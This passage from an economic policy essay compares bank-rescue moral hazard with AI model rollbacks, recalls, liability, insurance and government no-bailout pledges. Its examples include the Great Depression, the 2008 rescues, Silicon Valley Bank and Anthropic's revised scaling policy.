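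Banks whose chance of rescue was one standard deviation above the average had a 9.4 per cent probability of distress, compared with 6.6 per cent for banks one standard deviation below it. A bank was in distress if the authorities judged that it could not survive without support. The result depends on the assumption about regional politics. If politicians who favoured rescues also pressed local banks to make risky loans, the estimate would be too high.

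An earlier version, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011), covered 3,517 banks and also tested whether supervisors could counteract moral hazard. Warnings had no effect on it in the main estimate. Action against a bank's managers, such as refusing an appointment or limiting their powers, reduced the probability of distress by 0.62 percentage points, and fines reduced it by 0.45 points. The estimate for fines was statistically weak for many banks, but fines also reduced moral hazard on most of the other risk measures Dam and Koetter tried, while action against managers did not. This is the closest evidence from banking to a test of the penalty in the worked example, and it supports the penalty.

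The United States carried out a much larger rescue during the financial crisis. Under the Capital Purchase Program, which began in October 2008, the Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 financial firms. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, collected the records of 521 listed firms. Of these, 416 applied for money and the government approved 329, so Duchin and Sosyura could compare approved firms with similar firms that the government turned down.

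After approval, banks accepted a larger share of applications for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income, a rise of 4.9 percentage points compared with rejected banks. They also moved money from safe securities, such as government bonds, into riskier ones. The ratio of their capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) to their assets rose by 13.6 per cent, but their risk of default rose by 21.4 per cent, both compared with rejected banks. Regulators watching the capital ratio would have thought these banks safer, because the banks had mostly switched to riskier assets within categories that the rules treated alike.

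Duchin and Sosyura found a similar increase in risk among approved firms that never took the money, which suggests that the banks were responding more to a sign of government protection than to the extra capital. However, officials did not choose the approved firms at random and might have picked banks that were already heading for trouble. Duchin and Sosyura tried to rule this out by matching banks with similar finances and by using banks' links to members of Congress to predict approval. The results held, though neither method can exclude every hidden difference between approved and unapproved banks.

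How a government presents a rescue may also matter. Duchin and Sosyura contrast their findings with those of Berger, Bouwman, Kick and Schaeck, who found that German banks generally took less risk after compulsory injections of capital. American banks approved for aid could infer that the government considered them worth supporting, while the German injections went to the weakest banks and put them under close watch. By analogy, a rollback that brings inspectors into the company should harm its incentives less than one that ends with a public apology.

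### What rescues prevent

Moral hazard has to be weighed against the failures that rescues prevent. Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, measured the benefit of rescues in Mississippi. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta served the southern half of the state and followed Bagehot's advice to lend freely in a panic. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis served the northern half. Its directors believed that credit should shrink in a recession, and it required banks to pledge two dollars of assets for every dollar they borrowed. Both halves had the same state laws and bank supervisors.

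A panic reached Mississippi in December 1930. In the year to June 1931, 14.2 per cent of banks in the Atlanta half closed their doors at least temporarily, compared with 39.5 per cent in the St. Louis half. The rates of permanent closure were 7.1 per cent and 18.6 per cent. The difference also appeared among banks close to the dividing line, where economic conditions were similar. In July 1931 St. Louis adopted a policy closer to Atlanta's, and over the following year the closure rates were similar, at 14.9 per cent in the Atlanta half and 11.8 per cent in the St. Louis half. This timing is strong evidence that lending caused the earlier difference.

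Jalil (2012), in *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression*, extended the comparison to counties along the whole border of the Atlanta district and estimated that Atlanta's policies reduced bank closures by 32 to 48 per cent.

There may have been some moral hazard in Mississippi as well. The Atlanta Fed had rushed to help in four earlier panics, so banks in its half of the state could expect it to do so again. In 1929 their capital averaged 11 per cent of their assets, while banks in the St. Louis half averaged at least 13 per cent. Banks that count on help can hold less capital, but such a small gap could have many other causes. Over the Depression as a whole, 38.7 per cent of the banks open in the Atlanta half in July 1929 had closed at least temporarily by mid-1934, against 59.2 per cent in the St. Louis half.

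A rescuer that wants both fewer failures and careful banks has to decide when to impose the penalty. Kelly, Arnold and colleagues, of the Yale Program on Financial Stability, reviewed 22 cases from this century in which authorities made emergency loans to individual institutions. They advise lending enough to get the institution through the panic and dealing with moral hazard afterwards. A high interest rate during a run uses up the firm's cash and can frighten its creditors further. Authorities who began with harsh terms often had to relax them. The loans alone did not solve the problem in any of the 22 cases, so the authorities could impose costs later, when they restructured the firm, merged it or gave it new capital.

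Case studies of this kind are good evidence that harsh terms can backfire in a panic, but weaker evidence that later penalties make other banks more careful. Still, the advice is consistent with the worked example, where the £25 million penalty changes the developer's behaviour as long as the developer expects to pay, whether on the day of the rollback or a year later. For AI, the advice would mean letting a developer roll back a dangerous model immediately and settling the penalty once the danger had passed. A developer that expected officials to lose interest by then would ignore the penalty, just as it would ignore a no-rescue pledge it did not believe.

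### Whether easy rollback leads to earlier release

O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers with good tools for correcting a model after release might play down its risks beforehand. Some developers treat release as a way to find problems. In a 2025 interview, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI's risks are real and that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

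However, releasing a model earlier because it is easy to withdraw is not always moral hazard. Suppose a new model has a 70 per cent chance of bringing society £10 million of benefits a year and a 30 per cent chance of doing £30 million of harm a year. On average, each year of use loses society £2 million. If nobody could withdraw the model, two years of use would lose an average of £4 million, so it would be better not to release it. But if the developer learns during the first year whether the model is harmful, and withdraws it if so, the second year brings an average gain of £7 million and the two years together bring £5 million. Limiting the first year to a tenth of the users would be better still if the developer could learn the same thing from it, because that year would lose only £0.2 million and the total gain would be £6.8 million.

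A developer that received all the benefits but paid for only a third of the harm would choose differently. It would expect to gain £4 million in the first year, so it would release the model to everyone at once, even if it could never withdraw it. The problem is that other people pay for most of the harm, and withdrawal at least limits how long they do.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, studied this choice in a more general economic model. In the model, a developer can test an AI system on some users before deciding whether to release or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm the system may do to others. They found that making developers pay for actual damage would not be enough to correct their decisions, because an optimistic developer does not expect to pay much. They proposed that a regulator first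 choose between a full release and a limited trial, and then use the trial's results to allow or forbid wider release.

Their model assumes that a withdrawal ends the harm completely. That is a reasonable approximation for some hosted services, but not for open-weight models, whose copies remain in circulation. The assumption also leaves out harm that continues after the withdrawal, such as harm from a weapon that someone has already designed with the system's help.

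Moral hazard can also arise between companies, when one relies on another to fix its mistakes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents an economic model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. If the law sets a minimum level of safety for the second company only, the first can spend less on safety because it knows the second must make up the shortfall. When that minimum is no higher than the level the two would have reached without a law, the finished product can end up less safe than it would have been. In the model, suitable standards for both companies avoid this problem and can leave both better off, since neither has to worry that the other will do too little.

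An expected rollback could have the same effect on the people who test a model before release, if they assume that the team monitoring it afterwards will catch whatever they miss. But the conclusions of both these papers come from assumptions about costs and beliefs, not from measurements of how long developers test their models or when they release them. The claim that easy rollback makes AI developers release earlier therefore rests on theory and on the comparison with banks.

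Researchers could measure the effect by comparing how thoroughly a company tests the models it hosts with how thoroughly it tests its open-weight models, which it cannot withdraw after release. More testing of the open-weight models would show that the ability to withdraw matters, but it would not be enough to show moral hazard, since extra care before an irreversible step is sensible. Researchers would also need to know how much of the harm from a faulty hosted model fell on the company and how much on its users.

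### Liability and insurance

Legal liability could replace the penalty. In the worked example, users bear £50 million of the harm when the developer rolls back a faulty model. If they could recover that money in court, the developer would bear the whole £80 million. Testing would then save it £3.2 million, so it would test. Unlike a fine paid to the government, damages would also compensate the people harmed.

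Liability fails if the developer cannot pay. A company with assets of £40 million can lose only £40 million, however much a court awards, so testing saves it £1.6 million, which is less than the testing costs. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Guerreiro and colleagues found that liability also fails if the developer is too optimistic. If a company believed testing would cut the chance of failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, when the true figures were 5 and 1, it would expect testing to save only £0.8 million.

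Insurance can ensure that victims are compensated, but it can also create moral hazard. If an insurer covers the full £80 million and charges every developer the same premium, testing saves a developer no money. Insurers often respond by making customers pay the first part of any loss. Here that part would have to exceed £50 million to make testing worthwhile, and the company with £40 million could not pay it. The insurer would instead have to check whether the company had tested. Ignoring its own costs and profit, it could charge £0.8 million to companies that had and £4 million to those that had not, and the £3.2 million difference would be enough to make testing worthwhile.

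The company might still prefer to go without insurance. Without testing or insurance, its expected loss would be 0.05 × £40 million, or £2 million, whereas testing and the lower premium would together cost £2.8 million. Insurance would therefore make the least solvent developers more careful only if the law or their customers required it.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that insurance could make AI developers more careful despite the moral hazard, because their existing reasons for care are too weak. Developers are racing one another for a huge market. Each pays for its own safety research while rivals share the benefits, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company responsible. Trout works for a firm that insures AI risks, though the research predates that job.

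Trout's evidence comes from older industries. In nuclear power, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. After American states made employers liable for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery also contributed.

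Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, argue that liability insurers are unlikely to set prices in a way that encourages AI companies to reduce risk. Trout accepts part of their case. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because written findings could have become evidence of negligence. This protected the insurer from lawsuits but kept the company from learning what had gone wrong. To fix this, Trout proposes a legal duty to disclose incidents, along with liability for catastrophes that does not require proof of negligence.

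AI also changes quickly, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones. Trout suggests insurers could test systems themselves by trying to make them misbehave, much as cyber insurers now scan their customers' networks for weaknesses. Even an insurer that could judge only the size of a developer's business would charge more as the business grew, which would discourage reckless expansion but would not reward testing.

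For the largest risks, Trout proposes a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the AI companies would own together. Its members would have a reason to watch one another because they would pay for one another's disasters. German banks had a similar arrangement, in which their associations' insurance funds paid for the rescues that Dam and Koetter studied, but banks still took more risk when they expected to be rescued. A mutual for AI companies would probably face the same problem unless it could inspect its members and charge careless ones more.

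## Whether a threat to stop, or a pledge not to rescue, is believed

A government's threat to stop dangerous models, or its promise not to rescue the companies that make them, makes developers careful only if they believe it. Both are easy to announce when nothing is wrong. But when officials have to act on them, hospitals may be relying on the model or the company may be about to collapse, and the officials may have good reasons not to follow through.

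### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one when the time comes to act. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain on which it would be better for nobody to build. If the government would never pay for flood defences there, and people knew it, they would live somewhere else. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost, and people can foresee that the government will pay. So they build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams and levees.

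Kydland and Prescott assumed that officials had an agreed aim, understood how their actions worked and considered all the later effects of each decision. Such officials can still do worse than officials bound by a rule. People decide where to build based on what they expect officials to do, and by the time officials decide about levees, it is too late to change those expectations. Choosing the best action at each moment gives the best overall result only if people's earlier decisions do not matter or do not depend on what they expect officials to do.

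A law against building on the plain would solve the problem. Patents work in a similar way. Once an invention exists, society would gain from letting everyone copy it, but governments protect patents because inventors who expected copying would have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics for this article and another they wrote together.

### How a developer becomes too costly to stop

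Suppose officials discover that a model is dangerous and expect it to do £50 million of harm if it stays in use. Stopping it would cause an outage for the people and businesses that use it. Officials would stop the model if the outage cost those users £20 million, but would leave it running if it cost them £80 million. A developer whose customers would lose more than £50 million from an outage therefore has little reason to believe a threat to stop dangerous models.

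The developer can foresee this when it decides how carefully to test. Suppose its model has a 10 per cent chance of proving dangerous, and £2 million of testing would cut that to 2 per cent. A stop would cost the developer £40 million in business lost to rivals. If it expects officials to act, testing saves it 0.08 × £40 million, or £3.2 million, which is more than the testing costs, so it tests. Testing saves it nothing if it expects officials to leave the model running.

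| Cost of an outage | What officials do about a dangerous model | Does the developer test? | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20m | Stop it | Yes | £2.4m |
| £80m | Leave it running | No | £5m |
| £80m | Stop it, because a rule binds them | Yes | £3.6m |
| £80m | Leave it running and fine the developer £30m | Yes | £3m |

The second and third rows show the time inconsistency. Society does better if officials bind themselves to stop even a model that many people need, because the developer then tests and officials rarely have to act. But when they do have to act, stopping the model costs £80 million and prevents only £50 million of harm. The developer knows that without a binding rule, officials would leave the model running.

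A developer therefore gains from becoming indispensable. A developer that officials could stop would spend £2 million on testing and still expect to lose £0.8 million from a possible stop. It would pay up to £2.8 million to avoid both, for instance by offering hospitals discounts or making its product hard to replace. Developers want loyal customers anyway, so they could become indispensable without planning to. Users may also depend on a product emotionally. For example, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested at losing it.

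Officials can make the threat believable again by lowering the cost of an outage. If customers kept a second supplier or an older model ready, and this cut the cost from £80 million to £40 million, stopping the model would again be worthwhile. A narrower restriction could also work. If blocking one dangerous use prevented £35 million of harm and cost customers £15 million, officials would have reason to do it however much a full shutdown would cost.

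The fine in the last row works better than the binding rule because customers keep the service. The threat of a fine is also easier to believe, since collecting it does the public little harm once the danger has appeared. But a fine large enough to bankrupt the developer could cause the outage that officials wanted to avoid.

### Firms that share a flaw

A firm can also be safe from closure because many others are in the same trouble. In *Too many to fail*, a Bank of England working paper, Acharya and Yorulmazer modelled a regulator's response to bank failures. When only a few banks fail, the surviving banks can buy them. When many fail at once, the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. Each bank therefore has a reason to take the same risks as the others, which makes them more likely to fail together. They found that this incentive to herd is stronger for small banks, unlike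 the too-big-to-fail problem, which mainly concerns large ones.

Suppose five AI developers' models share a flaw, and each model is expected to do £50 million of harm. Stopping one model costs £20 million, because its customers can move to the other four. Stopping all five leaves customers with no alternative and costs £400 million, more than the £250 million of harm it prevents. Officials might stop one or two models and tolerate the rest. A small developer whose model could be stopped with little disruption could then be less likely to be stopped for a flaw that every developer shared than for one that only it had. Developers have many other reasons to use similar data and methods, so any effect of this incentive would be hard to detect.

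The legal scholar Kathryn Judge suggested that a new power for the US Treasury Secretary to guarantee debts in a panic should be limited by a promise that the first large financial firm to fail will get no help. Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz replied in *Emergency Guarantee Authority* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that the promise would be hard to keep because large financial firms tend to be exposed to the same risks. In late 2007, the biggest US banks and investment firms all had capital equal to between about 2 and 4 per cent of their assets. If one shock threatened all of them, the Secretary would be under enormous pressure to save the first.

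*Let the Worst One Fail*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, accepts that a government cannot refuse to support the whole banking system. But the government can still choose which banks to support. If it helps the best performers and closes or merges the worst, every bank has a reason not to come last. If officials could tolerate stopping only one or two of the five flawed models, they could likewise threaten to stop those with the weakest safeguards. The threat would be believable because each stop would prevent more harm than it caused. However, officials would need a reliable way to rank safeguards, and the public would still be exposed to the models left running.

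### How much one act reveals

Outsiders cannot see how determined officials are, so they judge by what officials do. Suppose a developer thinks the authority is equally likely to be firm or soft. A firm authority would stop a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, and a soft authority would do so 30 per cent.

If the authority stops the first dangerous model, the developer should raise its belief that the authority is firm from 50 to 75 per cent, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence ((0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75). If the authority fails to act, the belief falls to 12.5 per cent ((0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125). A later stop would then raise it only to 30 per cent, and a second to about 56 per cent. The authority would therefore need two stops to make up for one failure.

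These beliefs can decide whether the developer tests. Before any emergency, the developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the authority will stop a dangerous model. With the figures from the earlier example, the expected saving from testing is 0.6 × £3.2 million, or £1.92 million, slightly less than the £2 million that testing costs. If the authority stops a model once, the estimated chance rises to 75 per cent and the expected saving to £2.4 million, so the developer starts testing. If the authority instead fails to act, the chance falls to 37.5 per cent and the saving to £1.2 million.

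Here, a failure to act reveals more than a stop about whether an authority is firm or soft, because a firm authority seldom fails to act, while even a soft one sometimes stops a model. The reverse would be true if a firm authority acted 70 per cent of the time and a soft one only 10 per cent.

A stop is also stronger evidence of firmness when it was harder to order. If an outage would do little harm, even a soft authority might act 90 per cent of the time and a firm one 95 per cent, so a stop would raise an observer's belief that the authority is firm only from 50 to about 51 per cent. The US government forced the June 2026 recall three days after Fable 5's release, before customers had much time to build on it. The recall showed that officials were willing to confront a leading developer, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop a model on which hospitals had relied for years.

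### What investors believed about bank rescues

Such beliefs can be measured in banking, because investors lose money if they misjudge the chance of a rescue and their expectations affect prices. *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail*, one account from the American Action Forum, traces the idea that a bank can be too big to fail back to 1984, when the government rescued Continental Illinois, which had paid for risky investments with uninsured deposits from around the world. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, then announced that some banks were too big to fail and that all their deposits would be fully protected.

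O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, examined how bank shares responded to the Comptroller's announcement. Shares in the protected banks rose, and shares in banks left off the list fell, by amounts that varied with a bank's solvency and size. Investors evidently believed the promise and valued it. But O'Hara and Shaw found that investors had responded to the policy as the *Wall Street Journal* described it, which differed from the one the Comptroller intended. Officials who leave journalists to explain an intervention may therefore create expectations they did not intend.

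In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimates how expectations of rescue changed after the financial crisis. It covers six of the largest US banks from 2001 to 2023, using their accounts and the prices of their shares, share options and debt. Share and option prices help show how close investors think a bank is to insolvency, and debt prices show how much creditors expect to lose. If a bank is in danger and its debt still sells at a high price, creditors probably expect a rescue.

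The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) reports that before the crisis, prices implied only about a 5 per cent chance that the government would let one of these banks fail. Afterwards the implied chance rose to about 10 per cent and eventually to as much as 20 per cent. Berndt and colleagues found that, for the same risk of insolvency, the banks' cost of borrowing from large investors was roughly 170 per cent higher than before the crisis.

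New laws after the crisis also lowered investors' expectations of a rescue by creating ways to make creditors bear a failing bank's losses, and the expected chance of a rescue kept falling after the initial drop. But the government had rescued many other firms within weeks of Lehman's failure, so investors had evidence both for and against future rescues. Even after the new laws, prices implied an average chance of rescue of about 87 per cent. Duffie wrote in EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?* that it remained to be seen whether governments would have the resolve to use the new methods the next time a major bank was about to fail.

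The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 tested a different limit, the $250,000 per depositor that US deposit insurance covered. Most of the bank's deposits were above that. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss, and customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. *Bailouts* (Danielsson, 2026) recounts that the government used an exception for risks to the whole financial system to protect every depositor in full. The ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion. Their owners included technology companies and investors that could have checked the bank's health themselves, and Danielsson notes that rescuing such depositors gives them less reason to do so.

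The bank's shareholders lost everything, and other banks paid the cost through a special charge. Officials had helped customers beyond the expected limit without rescuing the owners. They could do this because the deposits were not the danger. With a dangerous AI model, officials could keep serving customers without prolonging the danger only if another model could take over the work. But they could still make the owner pay, as with the £30 million fine in the earlier example.

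### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Companies also make promises about stopping. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the company's existing safeguards but moved some more demanding ones to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

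Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the higher levels of protection, since a RAND report had found that keeping a model safe from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

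Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a "highly capable" model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are well protected, it will wait until its own protections match theirs. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that matter to international security. These promises are more believable than the old one because Anthropic would give up less by keeping them. A company that is well ahead can wait without falling behind. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to be sure.

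Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that it had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but a later version let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The commitment also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

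Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about this than to retain a promise it would not follow. But they thought dropping the promise also had drawbacks. An actual pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious, and breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public scrutiny. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

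Critics were more concerned with what Anthropic had gained from the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it would make future agreements harder, among developers and between developers and governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but he wanted Anthropic held to account for the broken promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the same day as the new policy, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that it had been easy to get the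 impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

The history fits Kydland and Prescott's argument well. The promise brought early benefits. By Anthropic's account, it pushed the company to develop stronger safeguards and encouraged others to adopt similar policies, which 11 other companies now have. The main disadvantage would have come later, when Anthropic had to stop while its rivals continued. The people bound by the promise could also rewrite it, and they did so before that disadvantage arose. Anthropic had published three more versions by the end of May 2026.

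Developers may still pause without the commitment. OpenAI, for example, halted some of its training in August 2026. But outsiders now have less reason to count on a pause that would let a rival get ahead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Like a ban on building in the flood plain, a law that the companies could not rewrite would remove the need to rely on a promise, provided the government enforced it.

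### "No federal bailout for AI"

The US government has also promised not to bail out the AI industry financially. On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a conference that the government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", as Tangermann reports in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. She meant the debt needed to build data centres, which a government guarantee would make cheaper. Friar soon wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure.

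The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (Newsio, *Trump AI czar Sacks says no federal bailout for AI*, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) cites unnamed officials as saying that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop.

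Sacks's reason is good when a single company fails because of its own mistakes. Its customers can move to a competitor, so refusing help does the public little harm, and lenders should believe the refusal. The reason is much weaker if all five companies have borrowed heavily on the same expectations of growth and those expectations prove wrong. This is Acharya and Yorulmazer's problem of too many failures, which a promise based on the availability of substitutes does not address.

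In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) rejected the comparison with banks, arguing that no technology company is too big to fail and that failure is normal in the industry. That has been true of many technology companies, but it could change if other industries came to depend on a few models or if enough lenders stood to lose from the same failure.

Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the government's promise. In a letter to Sacks on 18 November, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she noted that OpenAI had been publicly pressing for wider tax incentives and loan guarantees. In a January letter quoted by Senator Warren's office (2026), she wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public pay for any failure.

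Warren's letters point out that a government can keep a promise not to rescue a company after it fails and still subsidise its borrowing beforehand. Loan guarantees would make a later refusal harder, because taxpayers would already be exposed to the loss. The promise also rested on a social media post and anonymous briefings, which a later administration, or the same one in a crisis, could disregard with few legal consequences.

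The promise not to rescue could also conflict with the threat to stop. If officials ordered a heavily indebted developer to withdraw its main model for several months, the lost revenue might bankrupt it. Officials would then have to choose between shortening the stop, helping the company and letting it fail. A developer that expected them to shorten the stop would have less reason to fear being stopped.

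### When officials stop a safe model

Threats also give developers less reason to be careful if officials stop safe models as well as dangerous ones. In the earlier example, suppose officials stop 90 per cent of dangerous models and no safe ones. Testing then saves the developer 0.08 × 0.9 × £40 million, or £2.88 million, so the developer tests. If officials also stop 30 per cent of safe models, making the model safe reduces the chance of a stop by 60 percentage points instead of 90. Testing then saves £1.92 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't test, even though its model is more likely to be stopped than before.

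Mistaken stops might also make people take the next one less seriously. Tornado warnings offer some evidence, because about three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas using data from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill between 12 and 29 per cent more people and injure between 14 and 32 per cent more, other things being equal. The paper estimated that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of warning did. Forecasters therefore could not save lives simply by detecting more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms.

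This finding concerns deaths and injuries, so it does not show directly that people had stopped listening. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) asked more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States how they responded to warnings. The share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they sheltered or otherwise protected themselves, and people's estimates of that share were unrelated to the true figure. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, people may not remember or report their behaviour accurately. Some of the earlier studies that the paper reviews found that false alarms made people less responsive to warnings, while others found no such effect.

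The tornado research applies to AI mainly where a stop needs someone's cooperation. Unlike people who ignore a siren, users cannot keep using a hosted model after its developer switches it off. But if officials ask a developer to withdraw a model voluntarily, the developer can refuse, and it might do so more readily after a few mistaken requests. Judges and members of Congress might also become less willing to support the next order.

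Tornado warnings are also common enough for people to learn from many of them, whereas one disputed AI stop could shape opinion for years. Its effect might be larger than a single false tornado alarm's, but Simmons and Sutter's percentages don't show how much larger. And people can see whether a tornado arrived, but after officials stop a model, nobody sees what it would have done, so its developer can call the stop a false alarm even if the danger was real.

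## Keeping the conditions for intervention vague or publishing them

Officials who doubt they could keep a promise can avoid making one. Central banks have often done this with rescues through a policy called constructive ambiguity, in which a central bank does not say in advance which failing banks it will help or on what terms. The central bank remains free to help, and it hopes that banks will be careful because they cannot count on a rescue.

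Bagehot wanted the Bank of England to announce how it would behave in a panic. But by the 1990s central bankers preferred silence, although they had not settled on a name for this approach. The economist Xavier Freixas titled the June 1999 version of a paper *Optimal bail out policy, conditionality and constructive ambiguity* and the September version *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*.

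Freixas wrote that the doctrine had no substantial support in economic theory. He rejected central bankers' usual defence of it, that banks would take more risk if they knew the rescue policy. A sensible bank estimates its chance of rescue whether or not anyone announces the policy. Goodhart and Schoenmaker collected a sample of 104 failing banks, of which the authorities had rescued 73. A bank that knew this record could put its chance of rescue at about 70 per cent.

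### When a random rescue policy is best

Freixas gave a better argument for unpredictability. Creditors who expect a rescue lend to a bank more cheaply, so the rescue policy subsidises banks even when none is failing. A lender of last resort that counts this cost may do best to set a condition, such as a limit on the bank's uninsured debt, and rescue a random selection of the banks that meet it. Where creditors' scrutiny does a lot to keep banks careful, the condition can reverse, so that the lender helps banks with a lot of uninsured debt.

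A simpler example shows why leaving rescues to chance can help. Suppose a bank can spend £2 million on precautions that cut its chance of failing from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A failure without a rescue does £300 million of harm, of which the bank's owners bear £100 million. A rescue reduces the total harm to £120 million, and the owners lose nothing. If the central bank never rescues anyone, the precautions save the owners an average of 0.04 × £100 million, or £4 million. A 50 per cent chance of rescue halves that saving to £2 million, which is what the precautions cost, so the owners will take them if the chance is slightly lower.

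| Rescue policy | Is the bank careful? | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | £5m |
| Always | No | £6m |
| Just under half the time, at random | Yes | £4.1m |

The bank in this example knows the odds of being rescued, but not whether it will be. The central bank could publish those odds and lose nothing, so the argument supports choosing at random which banks to rescue more than it supports secrecy.

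The policy also depends on the central bank keeping to it. Once a bank has failed, a rescue costs society £120 million and a refusal costs £300 million, so officials who decided each case on its merits would always rescue. Freixas found that a lender that cannot commit to a policy becomes predictable, and banks arrange their borrowing to get the most from it. Outsiders would struggle to check whether officials were leaving the choice to chance, since even a fifty-fifty policy would produce three rescues in a row one time in eight. With events as rare as AI recalls, observers might wait decades for enough cases to tell.

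*A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* reaches a similar result, again by assuming the rescuer can commit to a random policy. In its model, the bank holds more capital and liquid assets than the rules require, unless holding them is too expensive.

Rescuing at random stops being useful when a failure would do enough damage. If an unrescued failure in the example did £1 billion of harm, always rescuing the bank would cost society £6 million on average, compared with about £7.6 million under the random policy. Freixas likewise found that the lender should always rescue a bank whose collapse would be costly enough.

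### When officials are uncertain themselves

Governments can also be unpredictable without planning to be. At the start of a crisis, officials usually do not know whether one bank is in trouble or the whole system is, and they may wait to find out. *Uncertainty as commitment* (Nosal and Ordonez, 2016) models what banks do when they foresee this delay. The delay hurts the worst performers, so each bank avoids taking more risk than its peers. This works as long as the government is unsure, even if it has no promise to keep, so the argument is more robust than the one for a random policy.

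Delay has a different effect when officials are deciding whether to stop a dangerous AI model. While they gather evidence, the developer keeps its income and the public bears the risk. Their uncertainty loses the developer money only after they stop the model, because it can't make sales while they continue to investigate.

### Favouritism and broken expectations

Ambiguity does the least to restrain the largest and most important firms. Freixas observed that it stops working once a bank is large enough, because everyone assumes officials will save it. In the example above, a large bank that put its chance of rescue at 95 per cent would be careless, while a small one that put it at 30 per cent would be careful. The large bank would also borrow more cheaply, which would help it grow.

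If officials state no rule, they can also help a friend and refuse a rival without anyone being able to prove that they broke one. Even honest officials come under suspicion. After the unexplained order of June 2026, observers disagreed about whether the government had acted against a dangerous model or a company it disliked.

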